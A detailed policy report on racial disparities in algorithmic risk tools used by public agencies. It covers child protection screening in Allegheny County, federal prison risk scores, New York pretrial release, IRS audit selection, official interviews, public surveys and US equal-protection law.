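Outside researchers can fill some gaps in the evidence from agencies' own reports by comparing decisions before and after staff began using a tool, or by comparing the tool's scores with staff decisions. The most thorough of these studies cover Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child protection tool Oregon adapted. Others cover the risk tool in US federal prisons, a New York City tool for defendants awaiting trial, and the selection of tax returns for audit. In these systems, racial disparities depended at least as much on the label and on what staff did with the scores as on the type of model.

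### How well the Allegheny scores predict

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, 13.5% of them Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) finds that about half of the reports to the county's child protection hotline concern a Black child. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding.

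The tool uses the county's records about everyone in the household, including past child protection cases, court cases and time in jail. It estimates how likely a court is to remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates, and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20. Staff see only the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more, the county investigates by default, and only a supervisor can overrule this. The model does not use race or the new allegation, and investigators never see the score.

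Allegheny County wanted more consistent decisions about which cases to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page by the county's Department of Human Services, reports that before the county adopted the tool, staff declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) tested the tool on 14,417 records of children whom the county had investigated. The team included some of the tool's designers, who had found two mistakes in their original test. Siblings from the same report could appear in both the training and test data, and the designers had used the test data as well as the training data to choose the model's 71 inputs. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was, so the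 new test used a version of the model built without either mistake.

One of their measures was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen child who went into care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The copy had an AUC of 0.74. When it flagged the riskiest 25% of cases, its recall was 54% and its false positive rate was 20%. The best newer model, which combined many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.80, a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 19%. Courts removed about 13% of investigated children within two years, so these figures imply the newer model would raise precision from about 29% to 32%.

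The same score corresponded to different removal rates for Black and white children. Among investigated children with the top score of 20, courts removed 50% of the Black children and 30% of the white children. A white child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with a score of 18. A random forest, one of the newer models, was better calibrated at low scores, but the mismatch remained at high ones.

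By the standard of calibration, the tool was therefore too harsh on white families, and correcting it would raise Black children's scores relative to white children's. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how well removal measures danger, since caseworkers and judges decide which children to remove. If they remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, this unequal treatment accounts for some of the 20-point difference, and recalibration would build it into the scores.

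At most thresholds, the model distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk children about equally well in most racial groups. But a single cut-off for everyone produced different false positive rates, with the highest for children recorded as mixed race. These results cover only children whom the county investigated, whereas staff use the tool on every report.

### What staff did with the scores

Staff did not follow the scores closely, although the scores could in principle have affected decisions a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 11,157 reports from the tool's early use. Supervisors overruled nearly one in four "mandatory" investigations, and staff investigated more than a quarter of reports at every score, including the lowest. Their decisions were more closely related to their own ratings of risk and safety, which they entered before seeing the score, than to the score itself.

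*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared these decisions with what would have happened if the county had relied on scores alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several identification numbers for the same child, and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with the corrected data.

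| Share of children investigated, or who would be | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Scores alone, everyone rated high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Scores alone, only those at the "mandatory" level | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The researchers mainly compare the 17.9-point gap from scores alone with the 7.1-point gap in staff decisions. Part of the difference arises because staff would investigate about 59% of Black and white children combined if they followed scores alone, compared with the 47% they did investigate. But the gap is 11.7 points even at the "mandatory" level, which covers far fewer children. So if a scores-only rule covered as many children as staff investigated, its gap would probably still be wider than the gap in staff decisions.

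County officials told the Associated Press that social workers could always override the tool and called the research "hypothetical", according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. They were right that the county never based decisions on scores alone, but the comparison suggests that requiring staff to follow the scores strictly would have widened the racial gap in the county's decisions.

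The results on accuracy were much less stable. With the original data, scores alone were right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, but with the corrected data, scores were right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can establish which was more accurate. Staff had also told the researchers that they were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so those outcomes are a questionable standard for judging their work.

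For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. It found no sign that staff were more willing to follow the tool for families of one race than another.

### Whether disparities fell after the county adopted the tool

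The gap between Black and white children hardly changed in Stapleton and colleagues' data, falling from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that the tool had not affected disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 79,725 reports from between January 2010 and September 2019, and staff could choose whether to investigate each one.

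The study compared the racial gap before and after August 2016. Most of its estimates also account for differences in the allegations, the source of the report, and the number and ages of the children. To compare similar reports from the two periods, it used scores the county had calculated retrospectively for older reports.

| Gap between reports about Black and white children | Before the tool | Estimated change |
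|---|---|---|
| Investigated, all reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| A child removed from home within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

For removals, the researchers used abuse reports as a control group. The county investigates all of these with or without the tool, so the tool can't be the cause of any change in their racial gap. The racial gap in removals narrowed by 1.7 points more among the reports that the tool could affect than among abuse reports. The published standard error implies a range from about 3.5 points to almost zero for this difference, so the result is less certain than those for investigations.

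The reduction was greatest among families with high scores, for whom the tool makes an investigation the default. This is compatible with the finding that scores alone would widen the racial gap. Suppose 70 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children have high scores. Staff investigate 70% of the high-scoring Black children, 60% of the high-scoring white children and 30% of everyone else. They investigate 58 Black children and 45 white children in total, a gap of 13. If they investigated every child with a high score and no one else, the gap would be 20.

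If the default leads staff to investigate 70% of high-scoring white children too, the number of white children investigated rises to 50 and the gap falls to 8. But if staff investigated every high scorer and nobody else, the gap would be 20 (70 versus 50). So a tool can reduce unequal treatment of people with the same score, even though following its scores completely would increase the overall gap.

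The example also shows that the gap can shrink without fewer investigations of Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly led staff to investigate more high-risk white families. As evidence, they cite a fall in missed cases, which are reports that staff did not investigate but in which a child went into care within six months. The rate of missed cases fell by 22% for white families, from 1.5% to 1.2%, and by 11% for Black families, from 3.0% to 2.7%.

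Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. However, among families with the highest scores, more investigations ended without a child going into care. These families may have benefited if the investigations led to useful help. If not, the tool added a burden for the families it was most likely to flag.

The studies probably differ on the overall gap partly because they use different comparison periods. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap was already below its earlier average in the three months before the tool came into use, so a study that starts shortly before August 2016 will find less change. They also counted reports instead of children, and classified a report as Black if it involved any Black child. Their yearly estimates show that the gap fell sharply in 2016 and later widened, while the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. The evidence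 that the default made decisions more equal for those families is therefore stronger than the evidence of a lasting change across all reports.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis. The researchers warn against assuming that other tools would have the same effect. In the Colorado trial, where a high score did not trigger a default decision, Grimon and Mills instead found the clearest reduction in disparities among low-scoring children.

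### Cut-offs and household scores

A county can change whom it flags without changing the model's estimates, by changing how it converts probabilities into scores or where it sets the cut-off. Each of Allegheny's 20 scores originally covered 5% of cases, however much their risks differed, so two families with a score of 19 could differ more in risk than a family with a score of 6 and one with a score of 10. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of a 20-point scale "was not a principled decision".

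Showing only the highest score in a household also makes larger households more likely to reach the "mandatory" level. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of reaching that level, compared with 15% for a household with one child. Siblings' scores are closely related, so the real difference is smaller. But reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so showing only the highest score could raise the number of Black families at the "mandatory" level even if every child's estimate were correct.

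This may help explain why the tool flagged so many families. The designers set the original cut-off to capture the riskiest 15% of cases, yet 26% of the children in the corrected data were at the "mandatory" level. Changes in the reports could also have contributed, since a new state law expanded the duty to report suspected abuse after the period the training data covered.

In 2023, Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) criticised such design choices, including the cut-offs. They tested an alternative method and report on the ACLU of Florida website that it did not meaningfully change accuracy, even by the designers' own definition. They asked the county and the designers to comment on their paper but received no response. If their result is right, the county could not defend its original choice on accuracy alone, and would have to explain why it flagged these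 families rather than those the alternative would have flagged.

Allegheny County DHS still uses the tool, according to its current page. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that in January 2023 the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool might discriminate against families with disabilities. The county's page now describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years, although the model predicts removal by a court.

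### Federal prisons: accuracy and over-prediction

Staff decisions matter less when the law attaches consequences directly to a score. US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate whether a person will reoffend after release, and people in its lower risk categories can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress required both the tool and an annual review of it, which the National Institute of Justice hires outside consultants to do.

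The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) puts the AUC of PATTERN version 1.3 between 0.75 and 0.79, close to the figures for the Allegheny models. The institute's fourth review, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers overall accuracy, changes in people's scores over time, and racial and ethnic neutrality, and includes information on individual score items by race and ethnicity.

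A good AUC within each group does not rule out bias between groups, so reviewers need a separate test of neutrality. If a tool added ten points to every Black person's score, the order of scores among Black people would stay the same, and so would the AUC for that group. Reviewers can detect this bias by checking calibration. For example, if 30% of Black people and 36% of white people with a score of 40 reoffend, the tool over-predicts Black people's risk relative to white people's.

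Version 1.3 introduced new item weights and new risk categories, which affect fairness differently. New weights can change the order in which the tool ranks people. If prior convictions overstate the risk of Black people, for example, assigning fewer points to convictions could reduce over-prediction, though it might also make the tool less accurate. New category boundaries only change how many people qualify as low-risk. Raising the low-risk limit from 35 to 40 points would help people of every race who score between those values, but Black people with 40 points would still have a lower risk than white people with the same score.

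Changing the score limit for earlier release can help a group more than correcting the tool's weights. If many Black prisoners score just above the limit, raising it could let many of them earn earlier release. A review that reported only over-prediction would miss this benefit, so officials also need to compare the share of each group that qualifies and each group's false positive rate.

### New York: a biased label and a rule outside the model

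*Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool* (Lum and Shah, 2019) shows how far these measures can disagree. Supervised release lets defendants await trial in the community under supervision, and the tool excluded anyone it rated as having a high risk of being arrested for a felony before their case ended. The study examined 92,004 defendants arrested in the first half of 2009 and compared predictions with outcomes for the 47,370 who were free before trial. The AUC was similar for white (0.64), Black (0.66) and Hispanic (0.68) defendants.

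In every risk category except the lowest, white defendants were less likely to be rearrested than Black or Hispanic defendants. By that measure, the tool was too harsh on white defendants. Yet among defendants who were not rearrested for a felony, it rated 7% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 5% of Hispanic and 3% of white defendants. Black defendants in this group were therefore about twice as likely as white defendants to lose access to the programme.

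The label makes both comparisons doubtful. The data come from the peak years of "stop, question and frisk" policing in New York. A federal court later found that the city had applied the practice in a racially discriminatory way. Nearly 30% of the felony arrests in the data were for drugs. In Manhattan, police made 4.5 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.3 per 1,000 white residents. Lum and Shah could not determine how much of that difference came from enforcement. If much of it did, the apparent harshness towards white defendants may roughly correct for a biased label, though apparently not by design.

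State rules made some defendants charged with violent felonies ineligible whatever their score, and 12.7% of Black defendants had such a charge, compared with 7.3% of white defendants. This disparity was almost as large as the one produced by the tool, which rated 11% of Black defendants and about 5% of white defendants as high-risk. Equalising the scores would therefore have left much of the gap in eligibility in place.

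In 2019 the city raised the threshold for a high-risk rating, which made many more people eligible for supervised release. After New York State reformed its bail laws in January 2020, supervised release became an option for all defendants with pending cases, according to MDRC's *Supervised Release Final Report*. Lum and Shah point out that nobody had shown that the high-risk defendants who were originally excluded were unsuitable for the programme, and these defendants might have benefited from it most.

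### Tax audits: estimating a gap without data on race

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not ask taxpayers their race, unlike New York, which had records of each defendant's race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They had access to 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

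Researchers without data on race often use names and addresses to estimate the probability that a person belongs to a racial group. A simple method would count someone with a 50% probability of being Black as half a Black taxpayer and half a non-Black one. Suppose the IRS audits ten of 1,000 taxpayers who each have that 50% probability. The method would assign five audits to each group and find no gap in audit rates, even if all ten audited taxpayers were Black.

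Elzayn and colleagues therefore used partial identification, which produces a range instead of a single figure. The range runs from the smallest to the largest gap that fits both the data and a set of stated assumptions about what the data leave out. Even the smallest gap here is large, so the uncertainty about each person's race does not overturn the main finding, though the finding still depends on those assumptions.

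*Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, reports that an earlier version of the study put the gap in audit rates at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Together with the ratios, this implies that the IRS audited roughly 1.2 to 1.6% of Black taxpayers and 0.3 to 0.4% of others in a given year.

### What the audit model was looking for

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which the government pays to low-income workers even if they owe no income tax. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant, so Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit cannot explain the whole disparity.

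Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity among claimants to a policy choice. The IRS gave priority to finding people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, rather than people who had underpaid tax in other ways. Two invented returns show how this changes the ranking:

| | Return 1 | Return 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely problem | The child may not qualify for the credit | The owner may have hidden business income |
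| Expected overclaimed credits | $2,400 | $300 |
| Expected underpaid tax of all kinds, including overclaimed credits | $2,400 | $4,300 |

A model trained to predict overclaimed credits would select return 1, while a model trained to predict all underpaid tax would select return 2, even if each predicted its own label perfectly. If Black claimants are more likely to have returns like the first, changing the label would reduce the disparity without any constraint on race.

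The researchers simulated a model that looked for all underreported tax and audited the same number of claimants. The share of audited taxpayers who were Black fell, and the audits detected more unpaid tax. The IRS would have audited more claims about business income and deductions, and fewer about whether a child qualified as a dependant. An agency that judged this model only by how well it predicted overclaimed credits would have considered it less accurate, even though it improved both equity and revenue.

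The change would also have raised the cost of each audit. Checking business income takes more work than asking a parent to prove that a child lives at home, and the IRS has often said that it lacks the resources to examine complex returns. If an audit costs $200 for return 1 and $3,000 for return 2, auditing return 2 brings in more money, but after costs the IRS gains $2,200 from return 1 and only $1,300 from return 2. The simulation kept the number of audited claimants fixed, so an agency with a fixed budget would have to compare the extra revenue with the extra staff time before deciding how far to change its target.

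## Interviews with officials and surveys of the public

Methods for trading accuracy against equity assume that an official chooses among several models, knowing how each one treats different groups. Researchers have interviewed public employees and contractors about how they choose models, and found that officials often lacked the figures to make this comparison. Researchers have also asked members of the public which compromise they would prefer. Those who saw figures mostly accepted some loss of efficiency, but their answers depended on how the researchers framed the question.

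Most of the evidence on officials comes from three sets of interviews. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for governments in five countries other than the US. In these interviews, held in late 2016, they asked each person to describe a project, then steered the conversation towards fairness and accountability. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, asked 16 people at three US agencies (six leaders, six researchers or developers, and four frontline managers or workers) how they decide whether to build or adopt a tool. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how they buy AI, including chatbots as well as risk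 scores.

The interviewees are not a representative sample. Kawakami and colleagues found 19 suitable agencies, but only three took part. Johnson and colleagues started with their own professional contacts, and their sample was mostly large cities. Agencies that agree to talk to researchers probably think about fairness more than others do, so the problems they describe may be worse elsewhere. The interviews can show how a problem arises, but they include too few people to show how common it is.

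### Who makes the choice

A contractor hired by a big-city police department to build a score for knife crime among gang members agreed a target accuracy of about 75% with the police before starting. The target left room to give up some accuracy for simplicity, so the contractor cut the inputs from 18,000 to 8. The contractor also built the model with and without sensitive inputs and let the police decide whether the gain in prediction was worth having. But that gain does not show how many people in each group a model would wrongly flag, so the police saw only the accuracy side of the trade-off.

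More often, Veale and colleagues found, practitioners handled fairness by choosing the model's inputs, which they treated as the main and sometimes the only point of control. A modeller at a justice ministry left out race, although it predicted reoffending and a senior foreign academic had asked why the ministry did not use it. The modeller called this an ethical decision and also worried that the label recorded convictions rather than offences. A modeller at a tax agency kept an informal list of inputs to avoid, including age and location, although the law allowed their use. These concerns are sensible, but New York's model had a racial gap even though it did not use race. An agency that controls only its inputs does not know what combination of accuracy and disparity its model produces.

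An ethics committee can also choose between accuracy and equity without discussing a trade-off. One police department had a model that ranked people by their vulnerability as victims, and its ethics committee advised staff to work down the list in order. This amounts to a single threshold for everyone, which would rule out setting a separate number of places for each group, even if the ranking missed many more vulnerable people in one group than in another.

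Senior officials may decide only whether to use a tool. A manager told Kawakami and colleagues that their agency had built a child-protection risk score but never used it because a director opposed it. The director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, wondered how the tool would have rated their own family. The manager believed it would have given the family a very low score. Error rates for young minority parents would have helped to answer the director's question and might have pointed to an adjustment.

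The people who know most about the label may have no say in choosing it. Frontline staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they could not influence what a model predicted or whether workers were free to depart from its score. Developers consulted them later, for example by asking frontline managers whether the most heavily weighted inputs made sense. One worker said that colleagues in a pilot ran the tool without really evaluating it. A researcher at one of the agencies complained that colleagues picked outcomes that mattered to the agency, such as federal targets, over those that mattered to the people it served. The choice of label had a large effect on disparities in tax audits and hospital care, so asking frontline staff about it early could matter more than asking them to test the finished tool. Oregon's work group and the Los Angeles policy staff at least took part in discussions of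 the fairness measure.

### What buyers can find out

Five of the seven cities in the procurement interviews could not develop AI themselves, so they relied on vendors for information. Three of the 19 employees interviewed described vendors who refused to provide accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. Without those figures, a city may know how accurate a tool is overall, but it cannot measure the disparity between groups or compare the tool with a fairer one.

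A city official told Kawakami and colleagues about a tool the city had bought to assess the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the tool's scores favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the vendor refused, saying the information was "proprietary". The official wanted tougher contracts but feared that vendors would sell to less demanding customers instead.

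Disclosing performance figures helps only if someone can interpret them. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared (the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains) but could not tell whether the values were good. Vendors also test their products on their own data, which makes the products difficult to compare, and a model with nearly equal recall across racial groups in those data may not have it in the buyer's city.

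The way cities buy technology adds to the problem. They usually have to sign a contract before they can use a tool, and they seldom renegotiate it when a fault appears. Johnson and colleagues also found that most AI purchases avoid a formal tender, because the product is cheap or free or because the city joins another government's contract, so fairness questions in tender documents have no effect on them. Court and child-protection scores are probably expensive enough to need a tender more often than chatbots do, but price is not a reliable safeguard, since Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free.

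Reviewers' power to block a purchase made a difference. In one city, where every AI product had to pass a review, a manager turned down a vendor who called basic performance figures proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Even a helpful vendor needs the agency's own records of race. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends more complete demographic records, a record of which data are missing, and contracts that guarantee access to a vendor's evaluation results.

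### Explaining an adjustment and maintaining it

A police modeller who predicted where car accidents would happen told Veale and colleagues that managers were delighted by the model's accuracy of nearly 100%. But accidents, like child removals in Oregon, are so rare that high accuracy means little. The model's precision was only 20%, and the modeller found that managers understood this best as a one-in-five chance of an accident tomorrow at a place the model flagged.

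If managers are shown only a model's accuracy, they may also miss how much an adjustment worsens its predictions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 road sections will have an accident tomorrow, and a model flags 10 sections and is right about two. It makes 16 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.84%. If the adjusted model still flags 10 sections but is right about one, accuracy falls only to 99.82%, while precision falls from 20% to 10%.

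Officials also judge models by whether they understand them. Some tax agencies could have built neural networks but chose logistic regression or random forests, partly because their internal customers accepted these more readily. The head of analytics at one tax agency said that people lost faith in a model that left out their favourite warning signs, even before seeing its results. By this standard, setting a separate number of places for each group has an advantage over constraining the model during training. Anyone can understand a list with 48 places for one group and 52 for another, though it is harder to explain why those numbers give equal recall.

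Somebody has to recalculate the cut-offs as new outcomes come in, and agencies may depend on one person to do it. A manager called one modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force". Other modellers had recently changed jobs or were about to. The work also requires knowing how the records were produced. After a tip-off, one police force began investigating car washes for human trafficking, and its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. If the person who understands such changes leaves, the agency may go on using old cut-offs.

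Governments that buy a tool still have to evaluate and monitor it. Four of the city employees had evaluated purchased tools themselves, while seven thought that monitoring was the vendor's job. But vendors have little reason to report bad results, and they often provided no evaluations once a tool was in use, so an adjustment that looked good at purchase could later fail without anyone noticing.

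### Caseworkers and lawyers

In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, leaders and developers often thought that frontline staff distrusted algorithms because they did not understand them or feared for their jobs. The frontline staff gave other reasons, including extra data entry, inconsistent records, and managers who underestimated the work involved. Only four frontline workers took part, all from one agency, but their concerns were specific enough for an agency to check.

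One agency had tested a tool for deciding whether children in care could go home. Staff expected attorneys to cite a reassuring score in court even when workers knew of drug use or violence in the home. Separate thresholds for each race would make such a score harder to defend, because the same category could then mean a different level of risk for children of different races, as it did in Oregon.

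Some leaders and developers said that attorneys had advised them not to build new tools because the results might be used against the agency in a lawsuit. The same reasoning could discourage an agency from comparing models, since a plaintiff could use a document showing that officials had rejected a fairer one. This is an inference, because the attorneys' advice was about whether to build tools, but it is a plausible reason an agency might avoid measuring a disparity it could reduce.

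Staff often depart from a model's advice, as they did in Allegheny County, so choosing a point on an accuracy-fairness frontier does not settle who gets help. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) draws on months of observation at a child-welfare agency and interviews with 20 of its staff. Teams there made decisions together in meetings, where they had to consider several algorithms, policy limits and social-work practice. The justice ministry modeller told Veale and colleagues that staff sometimes used a score only when it matched their intuition. Helicopter pilots in one country disliked being told where to fly, but motorcycle police were happy to follow similar directions.

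### What official and institutional guidance recommends

Guidance for agencies tends to recommend an orderly process. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Fairness and Equity*, Avery, Agha and colleagues (2020) advise leaders to state their values before anyone builds a model. One team would then do the technical work, and a team of subject experts would check that the model did what the agency intended.

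Researchers tested part of this approach on felony theft cases from a large prosecutor's office. They built three models, which predicted how a case would end if the prosecutor treated the defendant as in the past, according to one definition of fairness, or as a member of the majority racial group. Prosecutors could compare the three predictions during training. For a Black defendant, for example, the predictions might be nine, seven and six months in jail, respectively. The prosecutor would see how much race might affect the outcome under the usual practice, without having to accept one adjusted score. The exercise was a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that prosecutors would decide differently.

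*Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) recommends that affected communities help choose the outcome predicted by tools that distribute public benefits. Its example from Nevada shows how much this choice can matter. The state used to give schools extra money according to their pupils' family income, then switched to a model that predicted which pupils might not graduate. The number of pupils who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000, and school districts cut programmes. If officials had discussed only which model predicted graduation best, they would have missed the larger decision of whether to base funding on that prediction instead of family income.

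The main difficulty with such advice is staffing. A city official told Kawakami and colleagues that many guidelines were unrealistic because they called for jobs, such as an auditor of algorithms, that cities did not have. This lack of staff may be why the templates of the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, have had some success. They give cities ready-made questions and contract terms for vendors, and the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied mostly planned to adopt the parts they considered most important.

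### What price the public accepts

The most detailed experiment on public preferences concerns language rather than race. GetCalFresh, run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food aid and advertises online to find applicants. Spanish speakers made up about 23% of people in poverty in San Diego County but only about 7% of the applicants from its ads. Reaching them costs more, so on a fixed budget, recruiting more of them means fewer applicants in total.

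For *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) ran real advertisements to measure this trade-off. The table shows their estimates for one bidding method. The row for a 42% share is derived from the other figures using their straight-line calculation.

| Share of budget for Spanish advertisements | English-speaking applicants per day | Spanish-speaking applicants per day | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
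|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

In the third row, Spanish speakers make up the same share of applicants as of people in poverty, which is equal recall if poverty is a good guide to who is eligible. Achieving this reduces the total number of applicants by about a fifth.

The researchers then surveyed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans, who chose repeatedly between pairs of options like these. Only 626 saw options in which Spanish speakers cost more to reach. The rest saw equal or reversed costs, as a check. Koenecke and colleagues describe the two realistic trade-offs as losing three or six English speakers for each Spanish speaker gained. However, their published figures for the six-for-one trade-off imply a loss of 29 English speakers for a gain of 10 Spanish speakers, or about three for one,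 so people who accepted it did not necessarily accept six for one.

| Estimated share of US adults in each party | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like the option with the most applicants best, lower rate | 26% | 46% |
| Like the option with the most applicants best, steeper rate | 27% | 48% |

Most people in both parties gave up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. The difference between the parties is clear, but the Republican majority is less certain because, with about 150 Republicans at each rate, the margin of error is around eight points. Support also depended on how much equality was offered. In a direct choice between the most applicants and a 23% Spanish-speaking share, 58% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats preferred the most applicants at the steeper rate, compared with 49% and 31% at the lower rate.

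The result reversed when the researchers asked whether people would rather help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three or six, depending on the rate). Majorities in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers suggest that people want a reasonable balance between the groups and do not put a fixed value on each additional applicant, which fits the many answers that favoured options in the middle. In the steeper case, the six-for-one question also required giving up more English speakers per Spanish speaker than the options did. An official could therefore get a different mandate from the same public by asking about one person instead of a whole programme.

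These results may not apply well to race. In the same survey, only 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported affirmative action at work, and still fewer thought race should be a major factor in college admissions. When the researchers reversed the costs, Republicans were still the group most likely to maximise the number of English-speaking applicants, even though this now reduced the total. Some of the apparent support for efficiency was therefore a preference for English speakers.

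Two smaller surveys asked about race directly, with mixed results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans using a scenario based on their simulation of free rides to court. Only 19% chose the plan that got the most people to court, and the most common choice was to divide the rides in proportion to the population. *Statistical Equity* (2020) reports a survey of 150 online workers, who chose between equal treatment and a rule that made up for past inequality. That rule got 134 votes when it was shown as a picture, but only 59 when the question was how to distribute government housing among racial groups, given how officials had distributed it in the past.

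Meier, Davis and Xu (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, ran two experiments in which people rated an invented US school district. They varied the district's overall test scores, its costs, and the scores of either low-income or African American pupils. People valued both high scores and equal scores, and gaps by income seemed to concern them more than gaps by race. Meier and colleagues conclude that the public is unwilling to trade one value for the other. But participants never had to choose between a better district and a more equal one, so the results show that people care about both but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

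All four surveys concern benefits, so their results may not apply to punitive decisions such as detention. The respondents also gave up nothing themselves, and some may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Koenecke and colleagues could not afford a Spanish version of their survey aimed at people who receive food aid, so it provides the least evidence about the people most affected.

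For benefits, though, the loss of accuracy may not be the main obstacle. Equalizing recall in Los Angeles reduced correct selections by three out of 109, proportionally far less than the fifth of applicants at stake in San Diego. Objections to using race could still block an adjustment that reduces accuracy only slightly. GetCalFresh, which did not have to consider race, has since changed its advertising budget to bring in Spanish speakers roughly in proportion to their share of people in poverty. Before choosing, it measured the trade-off and saw what the public preferred, much as technical researchers imagine an agency would.

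## What the law allows agencies to do with race

GetCalFresh could shift its advertising budget without sorting anyone by race. An agency that reserves a set number of places for each racial group has to sort people by race, and in the United States this method is the hardest to defend in court.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution binds states, counties and cities, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends that standard to any programme that receives federal money. A court first asks whether the government classified people by race. If it did, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

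If an agency did not use race, a challenger has to prove that the government meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal results are not enough. *The Scales of (Algorithmic) Justice* (Sun and Gerchick, 2019) applies a later case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), to risk scores. Under *Feeney*, knowing that a policy will hurt a group is not the same as intending to hurt it. An agency can therefore keep its most accurate model without violating the Constitution, even if it knows that the model misses more people in one group.

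| What the agency does | Position in US constitutional law |
|---|---|
| Measures disparities by race | Lawful |
| Chooses the less disparate of two models that do not use race | Probably lawful, since appeals courts have upheld similar policies |
| Uses race in training but not in decisions | Unsettled, and scholars disagree |
| Sets different thresholds or numbers of places by race | Presumed unlawful unless it survives strict scrutiny |

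### Measuring disparities and choosing between models

Counting outcomes by race does not trigger strict scrutiny, because it gives nobody a benefit or a burden. The Department of Justice (2025) made this clear in the same rule that ended liability for unequal effects under its Title VI regulations. The Department kept a provision that recipients of its funding should have data showing how far members of minority groups benefit from their programmes. The Department and private litigants use such data as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

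The law is less clear on whether an agency may choose a model because its racial disparity is smaller. Suppose the county picks model 2 over model 1, giving up one point of precision for a smaller gap in recall. Neither model uses race, and each scores everyone with the same formula. But the county chose model 2 because of its effect on racial groups, and a challenger could call that a racial purpose.

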